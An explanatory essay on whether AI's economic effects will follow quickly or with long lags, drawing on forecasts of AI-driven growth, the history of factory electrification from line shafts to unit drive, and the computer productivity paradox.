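# Technology adoption lags and the productivity J-curve as guides to the future of AI

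## What are general-purpose technologies, and why do forecasters of AI study them?

A general-purpose technology is one that most of an economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Economists study these technologies because a handful of them seem to have driven much of modern growth, and because that growth came late. Electric power and computers both spread for decades before their effects showed up in productivity statistics. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use this history to study whether, if AI systems keep improving as fast as they have, the economic effects will follow within a few years or over several decades.

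People on both sides of this dispute expect AI to improve quickly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they expect it to affect GDP with "long and variable lags". They call growth of 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, which would be very high for a rich country but well below the 10–15% suggested by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Tim Harford's *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025) reports a wider range of estimates. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years, while the research group Epoch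 AI has suggested that growth could pass 20% a year once certain preconditions hold.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting contests), between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance that by 2030 AI would at least be finishing coding tasks that take a person five days and running semi-autonomous laboratories. Their median forecast for GDP growth was still 2.5% a year, half a point above the usual official projections. When asked to assume much faster progress, with AI running businesses as well as a competent chief executive, the median economist forecast only 3.5%. Most of the variation in the experts' answers came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would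 affect the economy, and less came from beliefs about how soon it would arrive. AI has advanced a good deal since the survey closed, so the capability forecasts may be out of date, but better models do not by themselves settle the disagreement about AI's economic effects.

In written reasons summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some of the economists explained their caution by noting that the productivity gains from electricity, cars and personal computers came several decades after each was widely used. These precedents influence current forecasts, so it matters whether AI belongs in the same class of technology.

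### Three criteria

The class got its name from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, a working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. Their complaint was that economic models had no way to tell the arrival of the microprocessor from that of "yet another electronic gadget". They proposed three marks of a general-purpose technology:

1. It is pervasive. It performs some generic function that a great many industries need. Steam engines and then electric motors supplied continuous rotary motion; computer chips supply binary logic. The range of uses is hard to see in advance, since few people would once have described mixing fuel and air in a car engine as a computing problem.
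2. It has room to improve for a long time. A kilobit of computer memory cost more than four dollars in the early 1970s and less than a cent two decades later.
3. It has "innovational complementarities" with the industries that use it. A better motor makes it more worthwhile for a toolmaker to design new tools around motors, and a supply of such tools makes it more worthwhile to improve the motor.

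Most of the theory rests on the third criterion, which explains both why the gains are large and why they are slow. A motor maker collects only part of what toolmakers gain from a better motor, and a toolmaker gets nothing for enlarging the market for motors. Each side therefore invests less than would be best for the two together, and neither can foresee well what the other will invent. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that when the two sides deal only through ordinary market transactions, innovation on both sides comes "too little, too late". Some delay thus follows from the original model, even without the history of factory electrification.

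*Generative AI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an ordinary invention, the light bulb, with a general-purpose technology, the dynamo, which generates electric current. Light bulbs raised productivity growth while people were buying them, but the effect faded once everyone had them. The dynamo affected growth for much longer because it enabled one new application after another.

In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) apply the three criteria to generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code. Improvement is the easiest to show. The cost of training a model of a given size halved roughly every eight months through 2024, and of the two graphics chips they compare, the one from 2024 provides nearly sixty times as much computing power per dollar as the one from 2007. Generative AI has also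 clearly led to further inventions, such as coding agents that edit files by themselves, toolkits that connect AI models to robots, and software for medical paperwork.

Pervasiveness is harder to judge. The US Census Bureau found about 17% of firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88% the previous November. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the samples. The Census sample represents all American firms, most of them small, while McKinsey's leans heavily towards large corporations. The polling company Gallup found that half of workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily.

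Baily and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. The OECD working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* reaches much the same conclusion. So do Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), though they add that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The label is therefore reasonable, and it is relevant to how large AI's effects may eventually be, but it doesn't indicate when they will occur.

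### From invention to diffusion

The "arrival" of a technology can mean its invention, innovation, adoption or diffusion, and the supermarket barcode shows how far apart in time these can be. Two Americans patented the invention, a pattern of lines that a machine could read, in 1952. Innovation, in the economist's sense, means turning an invention into a product that people can buy and use. For the barcode, that took a cheap scanner and a code that manufacturers agreed on, and a shop first scanned a product with that code, a packet of chewing gum, in 1974. Adoption happened each time a shop installed scanners. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through the whole economy, including the changes in work, skills and rules that its use requires. Food companies had to print codes on every packet, shops had to stop sticking a price on every tin, and chains had to learn to order stock using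 till records.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan applies a similar sequence to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk. He classes large language models as an invention and an AI code editor as an innovation, then splits diffusion into early adoption and a later stage of adaptation. He also gives each stage its own measure. Benchmarks measure inventions, so a record score is evidence about that stage only. Experiments on how much a product helps its users measure innovations, surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track adaptation.

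Forecasters often misunderstand each other because they have different stages in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under its human authors' direction, gives the example of a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both may be right.

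### The S-shaped curve

Adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve. At first only a few firms use the technology, because it is expensive and unproven. Then prices fall, firms copy one another, and the curve steepens. It flattens again once most firms have adopted the technology. The simplest version is the logistic curve, in which the share of firms using the technology, *s*, grows each year by *k* × *s* × (1 − *s*), where *k* is a constant that sets the speed. Growth is slow when *s* is near 0 or 1 and fastest when *s* is one half.

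Electric motors fit this fairly well. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg put them at under 5% of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 and over 80% by 1930. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% in about 1920, when, according to AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, electricity overtook steam.

Such a curve is much easier to draw afterwards than to use while adoption is still under way, because the early part looks the same whether the ceiling is 30% of firms or all of them. AI is near the bottom of the steep stretch by the Census figure but almost at the top by McKinsey's, because the two count different things.

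### Two lags

The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its use by a country, industry or firm. The productivity lag is the time between adoption and a rise in measured productivity. Suppose a grocer installed barcode scanners in 1984 but kept pricing every tin by hand, and reorganised the stockroom only in 1990. The barcode was patented in 1952, so the adoption lag was 32 years. If the savings came with the new stockroom, the productivity lag was six years.

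Many arguments about AI use evidence about the adoption lag to draw conclusions about the productivity lag, or the reverse. Sarma and colleagues, describing the case for rapid diffusion, note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. This shows that the adoption lag can be very short when a product needs only a web browser, but not how long a hospital or an insurer takes to get more done with it. According to studies that Sarma and colleagues draw on, sector-wide productivity gains from the electrification of American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption. That productivity lag is no reason to expect firms to be slow to buy AI.

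Counting users also doesn't show how much they use the technology. Narayanan cites estimates that 40% of American adults use generative AI but that it assists only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. From the share of hours, he calculates that AI raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range are a quarter of the share of hours, so the calculation assumes that AI makes the assisted hours about 25% more productive. The figures for use have surely risen since. Even so, limited use per person can explain why a widely used technology barely shows up in the national accounts, which is roughly the pattern the economist Robert Solow observed with computers in 1987.

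### Measuring productivity

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.5% a year in the United States in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, according to an essay for the Economic Innovation Group by Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago (2026). If that difference lasted ten years, it would leave GDP per head about 7% higher than otherwise.

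Output per hour can rise simply because each worker has more equipment. To separate that from better technology and organisation, economists calculate total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. The method is called growth accounting. Suppose that in one year a country's output grows by 4%, hours worked by 1% and the stock of capital (buildings, machines, software) by 5%. Suppose also that 70% of national income goes to workers and 30% to the owners of capital. On the usual assumption that each input earns what it contributes, those shares serve as weights:

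Labour productivity growth = 4 − 1 = 3%

TFP growth = 4 − (0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 5) = 1.8%

The remaining 1.2 points of labour productivity growth come from extra capital per hour: 0.3 × (5 − 1).

The 1.8% is a residual, the part of output growth that remains after statisticians subtract the contributions of the inputs they measured, so any measurement error ends up in it. Suppose firms spent part of the year redesigning their work around a new technology, and this effort added a percentage point to the growth of real output. If statisticians miss it, they record output growth of 4% instead of 5%, and TFP growth of 1.8% instead of 2.8%. Missing an input has the opposite effect. If capital really grew by 7%, because the new ways of working are themselves a kind of capital, but statisticians record 5%, then true TFP growth was only 1.2% and the official 1.8% is too high. Syverson, writing for the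 Economic Innovation Group, gives the example of a company that pays a team of employees to reorganise it for AI. The accounts usually record only the cost of this work, though they would have recorded an investment if the team had put up an office building.

Estimates of the residual are uncertain enough that economists can disagree about its recent direction. Syverson writes that the American pattern in labour productivity holds for TFP as well. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told the Chinese reporter 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that by his calculation the growth of labour productivity in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP. They look at different periods, which may partly explain the disagreement. The distinction between labour productivity and TFP also matters more than usual when spending on data centres is heavy, because new equipment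 can raise output per hour without raising TFP.

Forecasts of total factor productivity are no more certain. Acemoglu and, separately, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula to AI in 2024 but got very different results. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes the difference to their inputs.

### Two kinds of scenario

In a diffusion-first scenario, the speed of adoption and reorganisation sets the pace of AI's effects, whereas in a capability-first scenario, the speed of improvement in AI systems sets that pace.

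*AI as Normal Technology*, the essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor behind the slides, is a prominent example of the first kind, and Lifland and colleagues' work is an example of the second. The labels describe views about the bottleneck, not about how impressive AI will become. Moll and Imas, for example, expect extraordinary systems soon and long lags afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise treats how fast capabilities improve and how fast AI is adopted as separate unknowns, so a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

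## Why did electric power take decades to raise factory productivity?

The best-known account of this delay is "The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, who wanted to explain why computers had raised measured productivity so little. David and later writers take much of their engineering history from Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), which draws on what engineers and factory owners wrote at the time.

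According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881 and was selling power within a year. Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. The table compares Devine's figures for the electric share of machine-driving capacity in American factories with two measures of manufacturing productivity from the economist John Kendrick.

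| Year | Electric share of machine-driving capacity | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

David's dates are almost the same, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of the 1990 paper.

Output per hour in American factories grew by about 1.2% a year from 1899 to 1919 and then by 5.6% a year in the 1920s. Between 1919 and 1929, factories raised their output by 64% with 5% fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital. This surge began 36 years after the first factory motor was installed, but electric motors did not reach half of factories' power capacity until just before 1919, so for much of industry the wait was mostly an adoption lag. That does not explain why factories were so slow to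 install motors, or why the first half of the switch did so little for productivity.

### Shafts and belts

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine usually drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel "line shafts", about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and more belts ran from the countershafts to the machines. To start a machine, its operator pulled a lever that moved the belt from an idle pulley to a working one.

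Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. Belts passed between floors through holes that could let fire spread, so owners often enclosed the belts in costly towers. Factories also needed strong frames and several storeys, because stacking the floors kept every machine close to the engine, as Ristuccia and Solomou (2002) explain in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*.

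The shafts turned from morning until night even when most of the machines were idle, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room or the entire factory. Workers had to keep thousands of drip oilers filled and shorten the belts as they stretched. According to estimates Devine collected, turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

### A motor in place of the engine

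The first electric motors changed almost nothing about how factories were laid out. Under "electric line shaft drive", the owner replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts, belts and pulleys. When a visiting professor described the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, its motors stood in the basement next to the engines they had replaced, and a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill benefited from being able to get power by wire from a dam upriver, but its factory floor was arranged as before.

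According to Devine, these owners knew the faults of shafts and belts, and a motor was an improvement that required changes at only one end of the system. For big factories, though, a motor often wasn't an improvement. The engineer Louis Bell found in 1891 that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, because small steam engines wasted so much fuel. Large engines were fairly efficient, and large amounts of electricity were expensive or unavailable. The early buyers of motors were mainly clothing makers, textile mills and printers, who cared about cleanliness and steady speed. A few old plants kept the arrangement for a very long time, including a shoe factory in Maine that used it until 1962.

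### Group drive

In 1891 another engineer, H. C. Spaulding, proposed dividing the machines into groups, each with a short line shaft and its own motor. This became known as group drive. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, was probably the first large plant to use it, with 43 motors turning roughly a mile of shafting, or about 120 feet per motor.

A short shaft could point in any direction, so designers could change the building's layout. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main block, which would have been very awkward to power by belt from a central shaft. Owners could group related machines in specialised departments. They could also run one department at night without turning the shafts in the others, and a breakdown stopped only the machines in its own group. With no belt holes in the walls and floors, owners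 could put risky work in fireproof rooms, and many paid less for fire insurance as a result.

Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel for generating electricity was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even the largest of these savings came to less than 1% of total cost. Some buyers were clearly paying for other benefits. General Electric offered a mill in Columbia, South Carolina, seventeen ceiling-mounted motors that would reduce airborne dirt, produce no sparks in a room full of lint and take up no floor space. The owners accepted the company's bid even though it was the most expensive.

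### One motor per machine

Under unit drive, each machine had its own motor, usually mounted on the machine, and the overhead shafts disappeared. The motors were a considerable expense. Suppose each of ten machines needs up to 5 horsepower but averages 1. A single 10-horsepower motor can drive them as a group, since they rarely all need high power at once. Ten separate motors must each supply up to 5 horsepower, for a total capacity of 50. Devine reports that unit drive often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive.

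Electric drive also saved energy, because no power went into turning shafts, but the entire cost of driving machinery was probably closer to 5% than 10% of the cost of production. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said that electric drive would have been worth installing even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

Vauclain and others valued the freedom to rearrange the factory. They could place machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled a short distance in one direction. Overhead cranes could run where the shafts had been, and workers could carry portable tools to a heavy piece instead of dragging the piece to the tools. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without adding floor area. Skylights became practical, the air was cleaner, and machines ran at steadier speeds because there were fewer belts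 to slip. If a motor failed, only one machine stopped. A growing firm could add a wing without rehanging its shafts. According to one historian of the Scovill Manufacturing Company, this was that firm's main reason for changing over. Factories could also be lighter and all on one floor, since the walls no longer had to support the shafting.

In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker, summarising manufacturers' reports, said that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from early adopters speaking at engineering meetings, without a control group, so they are better evidence of what a well-planned conversion could achieve than of what the average owner gained.

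Nobody collected full statistics on which factories used group drive and which used unit drive, so Devine infers the timing from technical debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the electric utilities. He concludes that unit drive did not become the main form of electric drive until after the First World War. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many purposes in 1926. Much of the new electric capacity was therefore still turning shafts, which largely explains why productivity rose so little while the electric share climbed from 5% to 53%.

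### Why owners waited

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked. An invented example shows why keeping them could be sensible. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $90 per unit of output to run, while a new electric one would cost $75 per unit to run, plus $20 to pay for the building and machines. An owner who has already paid for the steam factory compares $90 with $95 and keeps it. Someone without a factory has to pay for a building either way. If a new steam factory would cost $90 per unit to run and $25 to build, they would compare $115 with $95 and choose electricity.

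New factories therefore mattered a great deal. An owner who converted an old plant bought the extra motors but still had a building designed around shafts, often with several floors. David and Wright cite a 1923 study of Japanese spinning mills in which the equipment for unit drive cost 10 to 27% more than the equipment for group drive. They point out that the comparison leaves out savings on the building, which only a firm putting up a new mill could get. Electric utilities looking for customers found that few manufacturers would scrap their own generating equipment early. Small firms planning new premises were much easier to persuade, and many of them had been renting shaft power along with their floor space. When investment was strong in the 1920s, American firms built many new plants and could design them for unit drive from the start.

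Japan offers a rough check on this explanation. Its steam age was short, and many of its small workshops had no engine to replace, so a small electric motor was their first source of mechanical power. According to the economic historian Ryoshin Minami, whose work David and Wright summarise, Japanese factories had switched further to electric power than American ones by 1930. This is consistent with old plant being the main obstacle, though Japanese firms also benefited from buying a technology whose early problems others had already fixed.

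Factories also waited because of the price of power. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in American factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves, so a firm that wanted motors often needed its own power station. By 1919, utilities supplied the power for 57% of motor capacity. Alternating current had made it practical to send power over long distances, and steam turbines had made large stations much cheaper to build and run than small ones. State regulation had also largely replaced regulation by individual towns, which helped utilities raise capital and connect whole regions. David and Wright say factory electrification really gained momentum in 1914–1917, when utilities' rates fell substantially after adjusting for inflation.

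Even with cheap power and money to build, people had to work out how to use the motors. In the 1890s most engineers advised against unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, for all but the largest machines. Machine tools came with pulleys for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted just 30% of their products to take a motor. That year an engineer, F. B. Duncan, argued that there would be no lasting progress until toolmakers completely redesigned their machines around the motor. A 1928 textbook still described this only as a "trend". Bresnahan and Trajtenberg later modeled this problem.

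Factory architects and managers also had to design around how materials should move between machines instead of how to get power to them. They might not do this well, and some utilities treated helping them as part of selling electricity. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free.

### The surge of the 1920s

David and Wright find that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919, by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929, and by slightly under 2% a year from 1929 to 1937. Growth accelerated in the 1920s in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had grown unusually fast in the previous decade.

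They also found that output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, rose in the 1920s in all but two of 17 industry groups, and rose more where electrification had gone further. This fits the engineering explanation well, since unit drive removed heavy equipment, made cheaper buildings possible and kept machines running for more of the day.

In the 1990 paper, David found that the growth of secondary motors statistically accounted for about half of the acceleration in productivity growth, which was roughly five percentage points a year. Secondary motors ran on power that the factory generated itself, and David used them as a stand-in for unit drive. The finding is an association across industries. A firm that bought many motors in the 1920s was probably also building a new plant, hiring different workers and adopting new methods, so the correlation probably includes some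 of the effect of those changes. The figure of one half is best read as a rough indication.

David and Wright themselves say that a purely technological explanation is inadequate, and they give equal attention to the labour market. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war cut off this immigration, and new laws in the early 1920s kept it from resuming. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly pay, relative to the general price level, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring and tried harder to keep their workers.

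In the 1920s, output per hour and output per machine tended to rise together in the same industries. Expensive labour alone would normally raise the first and lower the second, because firms would use more machinery per worker. David and Wright take the joint rise as a sign that electrification and the new labour market reinforced each other. An electrified plant with a fast flow of materials was easy to disrupt, so reliable long-term employees were more valuable to it. Separate motors also gave individual workers more control over their machines.

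The assembly line was spreading at the same time. Henry Ford's Highland Park plant had it working just before the First World War, and other firms copied Ford's methods quickly because he was unusually open about them. Highland Park used both group drive and unit drive, and David and Wright think that power delivered by wire suited the assembly line better than power from a shaft. They treat mass production, automated handling of materials and continuous chemical processes as "tributary" to electrification. Arguably, this makes electricity's share of the credit partly a matter of definition. Some of the new handling equipment did not need electric power, and electricity's share is smaller if assembly lines count as a separate invention.

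### Did the same thing happen in Britain?

If electrification drove the American surge, other countries should have had one too, at a date that depended on when their factories electrified. David and Wright think Britain did. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 0.6% a year from 1873 to 1913 and by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, and capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group. Parliament set up a Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. Productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the late 1920s, as one would expect if electrification was the cause.

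The British gain was much smaller than the American one, even though real labour costs in manufacturing rose at about the same rate in both countries between 1913 and 1924, roughly 4.5% a year. So rising labour costs can't have been enough to produce an American-style surge. David and Wright suspect that American managers had more practice adapting to high wages, and that the spread of high schools gave them workers who could learn new routines quickly. In Britain, apprenticeship was declining and nothing comparable had replaced it.

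Ristuccia and Solomou (2010), in *General Purpose Technologies and Economic Growth*, dispute several parts of this account. They estimated electricity use per manufacturing worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. For much of the interwar period, the American figure was about three times the European one, and American power was much cheaper. The other countries reached the American level of 1907 only in the early 1920s, and the American level of 1920 only in the mid-1930s. David and Wright had written that electric power was as widespread in British manufacturing as in American by the end of the 1930s. The two claims may be compatible, since a factory can run entirely on electricity and still use little of it per worker.

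Productivity gains did not closely track electricity use. Electricity per worker followed similar paths in France, Britain and Germany, but French productivity accelerated in the 1920s and British productivity mainly in the 1930s, while German productivity never rose above its old trend. Germany is a weak test because of the war and hyperinflation. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to argue that electrification reliably produced a productivity surge by itself.

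In a 2002 paper, Ristuccia and Solomou concluded that electrification could persuasively explain faster growth in the United States, Britain and Japan, with Britain and Japan 10 to 15 years behind the United States. But in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (2014), they reported no general boost to productivity from electric power.

They also date the American gains earlier. Their 2010 analysis separates the long-run trend in output per worker from swings of about 20 years, and finds that most of the lasting improvement came between about 1909 and 1924, while the gains of the 1920s were mainly cyclical. This would cut the wait after the first factory motor from 36 years to about 26. That date may be too early, because a method that fits a smooth trend tends to spread a sudden jump over the years before it. In Kendrick's figures, output per hour rose by 12% between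 1909 and 1919, and by 72% in the next ten years.

It is also unclear how much of the 1920s gain was temporary. In Kendrick's figures, output per hour was 17% higher in 1937 than in 1929. But in Ristuccia and Solomou's 2002 figures, labour productivity fell by about 0.9% a year between 1929 and 1938, a recession year.

Ristuccia and Solomou's objection to the idea of an early slowdown is more convincing. Several formal models predict that a general-purpose technology will first reduce productivity growth, while firms spend time and money adjusting, and raise it afterwards. David and Wright describe a "productivity pause" of about three decades before 1919. Ristuccia and Solomou find slow periods in the data, but these look like part of the usual long swings, and they cannot link a lasting slowdown to the arrival of electricity in any of the five countries. The gains can take a long time to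 arrive without a slowdown, because factories can keep improving at their old pace until their owners rebuild them. The American figures from 1899 to 1919 roughly fit this pattern.

Some economic historians would go further and drop the category of general-purpose technology altogether. Ristuccia and Solomou cite Alexander Field, who considers the criteria subjective. He surveyed eleven lists of such technologies and found that only steam, electricity and information technology appeared on all of them. Even steam fits the category awkwardly, because in 1870, more than a century and a half after Thomas Newcomen's engine, two-thirds of British steam power was still in coal mining, cotton textiles and metal manufacture. Electricity fits better, at least in breadth of use, because factories in nearly every industry adopted it within a few decades.

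## What explained the computer productivity paradox?

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists use the term Solow's paradox, or the productivity paradox, for heavy investment in a new technology alongside weak measured productivity growth. This puzzle led David to study the dynamo.

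*Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that output per hour in American private business outside farming grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988 and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996. It also reports that TFP growth fell from about 2% a year to 0.35% and then to 0.11% over the same periods. Yet the computer sector grew by more than 26% a year from 1982 to 1996, ten times as fast as the economy, according to *Has the Surge in Computer Spending Fundamentally Changed the Economy?* (1998).

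Productivity growth slowed around 1973, and the spread of computers did not initially revive it. The slowdown and the lack of a revival may have separate causes. According to *Computers and Productivity in the Information Economy*, the stock of computers began to grow appreciably only in the late 1970s, so computers are very unlikely to have started the slowdown.

### Errors in the statistics

Computers may have raised output in ways that statisticians missed. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so an index that rises too fast makes output growth look slower than it is. In the 1990s Michael Boskin's official commission concluded that the US consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year.

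David checked whether an error of this size could explain the slowdown. By his measure, TFP grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966 and by 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. Adding the full 1.1 points to the later period alone raises its growth to only 1.14%, still below the earlier rate. There is also no good reason to correct only the later period. A constant error lowers measured growth by the same amount in every decade, so only a growing error could make growth appear to slow.

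The error could have grown because the economy moved somewhat towards industries whose output is hard to measure. Construction, trade, finance and other services made up about half of private output in 1947–69 and 60% in 1969–90. But David calculates that this shift took 0.13 percentage points off the annual growth of labour productivity, or less than 12% of the slowdown.

New products may have caused a larger error. Statisticians tended to add a product to the price index only after it had won a substantial share of its market, so they missed the steep price cuts of its early years. David roughly estimated that new products rose from 9% to 46% of the average American supermarket's stock between 1975 and 1992. Computers made it cheaper to design and keep track of so many varieties, so the technology may have made its own benefits harder to measure. However, many of these products were minor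 variations that probably didn't make consumers much better off. The number of running-shoe styles on the American market, for example, rose from 5 to 285.

### Too few computers

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, had a simpler explanation, which was that companies did not yet own enough computers to affect national productivity much. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, give the figures for 1991–95. The stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year but earned only 1.4% of income, which is its weight in growth accounting:

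17 × 0.014 = 0.24 percentage points of growth a year

Nobody can directly observe what a computer earns, so economists inferred it from what an owner would need to earn to make the purchase worthwhile. In 1997 a personal computer had to bring in about 68% of its value each year: 30% to cover depreciation, 34% to cover the fall in computer prices, and 4% as a normal return. Even at that rate, computers earned a small share of income because they were a small part of the capital stock.

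This is probably the main reason Solow could not see computers in the productivity statistics in 1987. It is an adoption lag like that of electric motors, which for years supplied only a small part of factories' power. David accepts the arithmetic but objects that it does not explain the collapse in TFP growth. The calculation also assumes that a computer benefits only its owner. If computers were a general-purpose technology, they should have helped other firms too, so it is puzzling that those benefits were so hard to find.

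### Waste and rivalry

Some of the money spent on computers may have been wasted. David reports that owning a personal computer could cost a company ten times its purchase price, including support and training. In the mid-1980s, personal computers displaced dedicated word processors, which were built for offices that produced large numbers of contracts and insurance forms. Personal computers could do far more, but writing a letter now involved style sheets, file servers and backup copies.

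Studies of individual firms suggest that most spending on computers was not wasted. Frank Lichtenberg of Columbia Business School estimated that computer equipment and computer staff accounted for about 21% of firms' output but received only about 10% of the income. *Computers and Economic Growth* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1994) studied 367 large American firms from 1988 to 1992 and found that computers earned higher returns than other capital. It estimated that computers added about 1% a year to these firms' output growth. The firms that bought the most computers may have been better run to begin with, which would exaggerate the returns. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most of the spending achieved nothing.

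Individual firms can earn high returns without a gain for the economy as a whole. Suppose an airline builds a better booking system and uses it to win passengers from a rival. Its revenue per worker rises and the rival's falls, but the two together carry no more passengers than before. A study that compares firms' revenues would show a large return on the booking system.

Comparing whole industries avoids much of this problem, since firms that only take customers from one another do not raise their industry's productivity. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh found in *Explaining a Productive Decade* (2007) that information technology (IT) capital was linked to changes in industries' productivity growth in the 1990s. Rivalry therefore can't fully explain the returns found in firm-level studies, though it may well have inflated them.

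### Reorganising around the computer

David argued that companies had to reorganise before computers could raise productivity. He expected this to take decades, because it required new skills, forms of organisation and regulations as well as new equipment. Many offices used their first personal computers much as the Ponemah mill had used its first motors. They connected the computers to a central mainframe and used them to imitate cheap display terminals.

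American banks show what a fuller reorganisation involved. Cash machines reduced the need for tellers. Personal computers then let ordinary staff sell mortgages, loans and insurance on the bank floor, which had been mainly the branch manager's job. Regional managers could also monitor branches from a distance. Banks cut many branch managers and redefined the jobs of the people who remained.

If such changes take time, the gains from computers should increase over several years. For the working paper *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt used data on 600 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Computers contributed to growth even over a single year. In the 2003 published version, the contribution was up to five times as large when they measured growth over five to seven years. They attribute the difference to investments that firms made alongside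 their computers, such as new business processes. Errors in the data could explain some of the difference, because they obscure one-year changes more than seven-year changes.

Other studies measured these investments more directly. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt asked firms about teamwork, employee involvement and whether workers chose their own pace and methods, and found that the returns to IT depended on how a firm organised its work and how skilled its workers were. David notes that once researchers allowed for skills, training and reorganisation, most of the unusually high return to computers disappeared. The earlier studies had therefore credited computers with gains that came partly from this other spending.

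Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, tested how much management mattered by comparing American-owned workplaces in Britain with other workplaces there. Since all of them were in Britain, any American advantage was unlikely to come from American laws, customers or schools. The data covered more than 11,000 workplaces outside finance from 1995 to 2003. With other inputs held constant, 10% more IT capital was associated with 0.63% more output per worker in American-owned workplaces and 0.46% more in those owned by other foreign multinationals.

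The gap came from industries that used IT heavily, such as retail and wholesale trade. When Bloom and his co-authors followed the same workplaces in those industries over time, the figures were 0.49% for American-owned workplaces and 0.12% for those owned by other multinationals. American-owned workplaces also had more IT equipment, but this explained only about 0.2 percentage points of their 3.2% productivity lead over the others.

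Workplaces got more out of their IT after an American multinational took them over, but not after a takeover by a multinational from another country. In a separate survey covering seven European countries, American firms were readier to promote and reward good workers and to remove poor ones. These practices accounted for most of the American advantage in using IT. Buyers may choose workplaces that are already about to improve, so the takeover results alone don't prove that American ownership caused the gains. Together, the two sets of results are still good evidence that the value of a computer depends on management, but weaker evidence about how long a firm needs to change its management.

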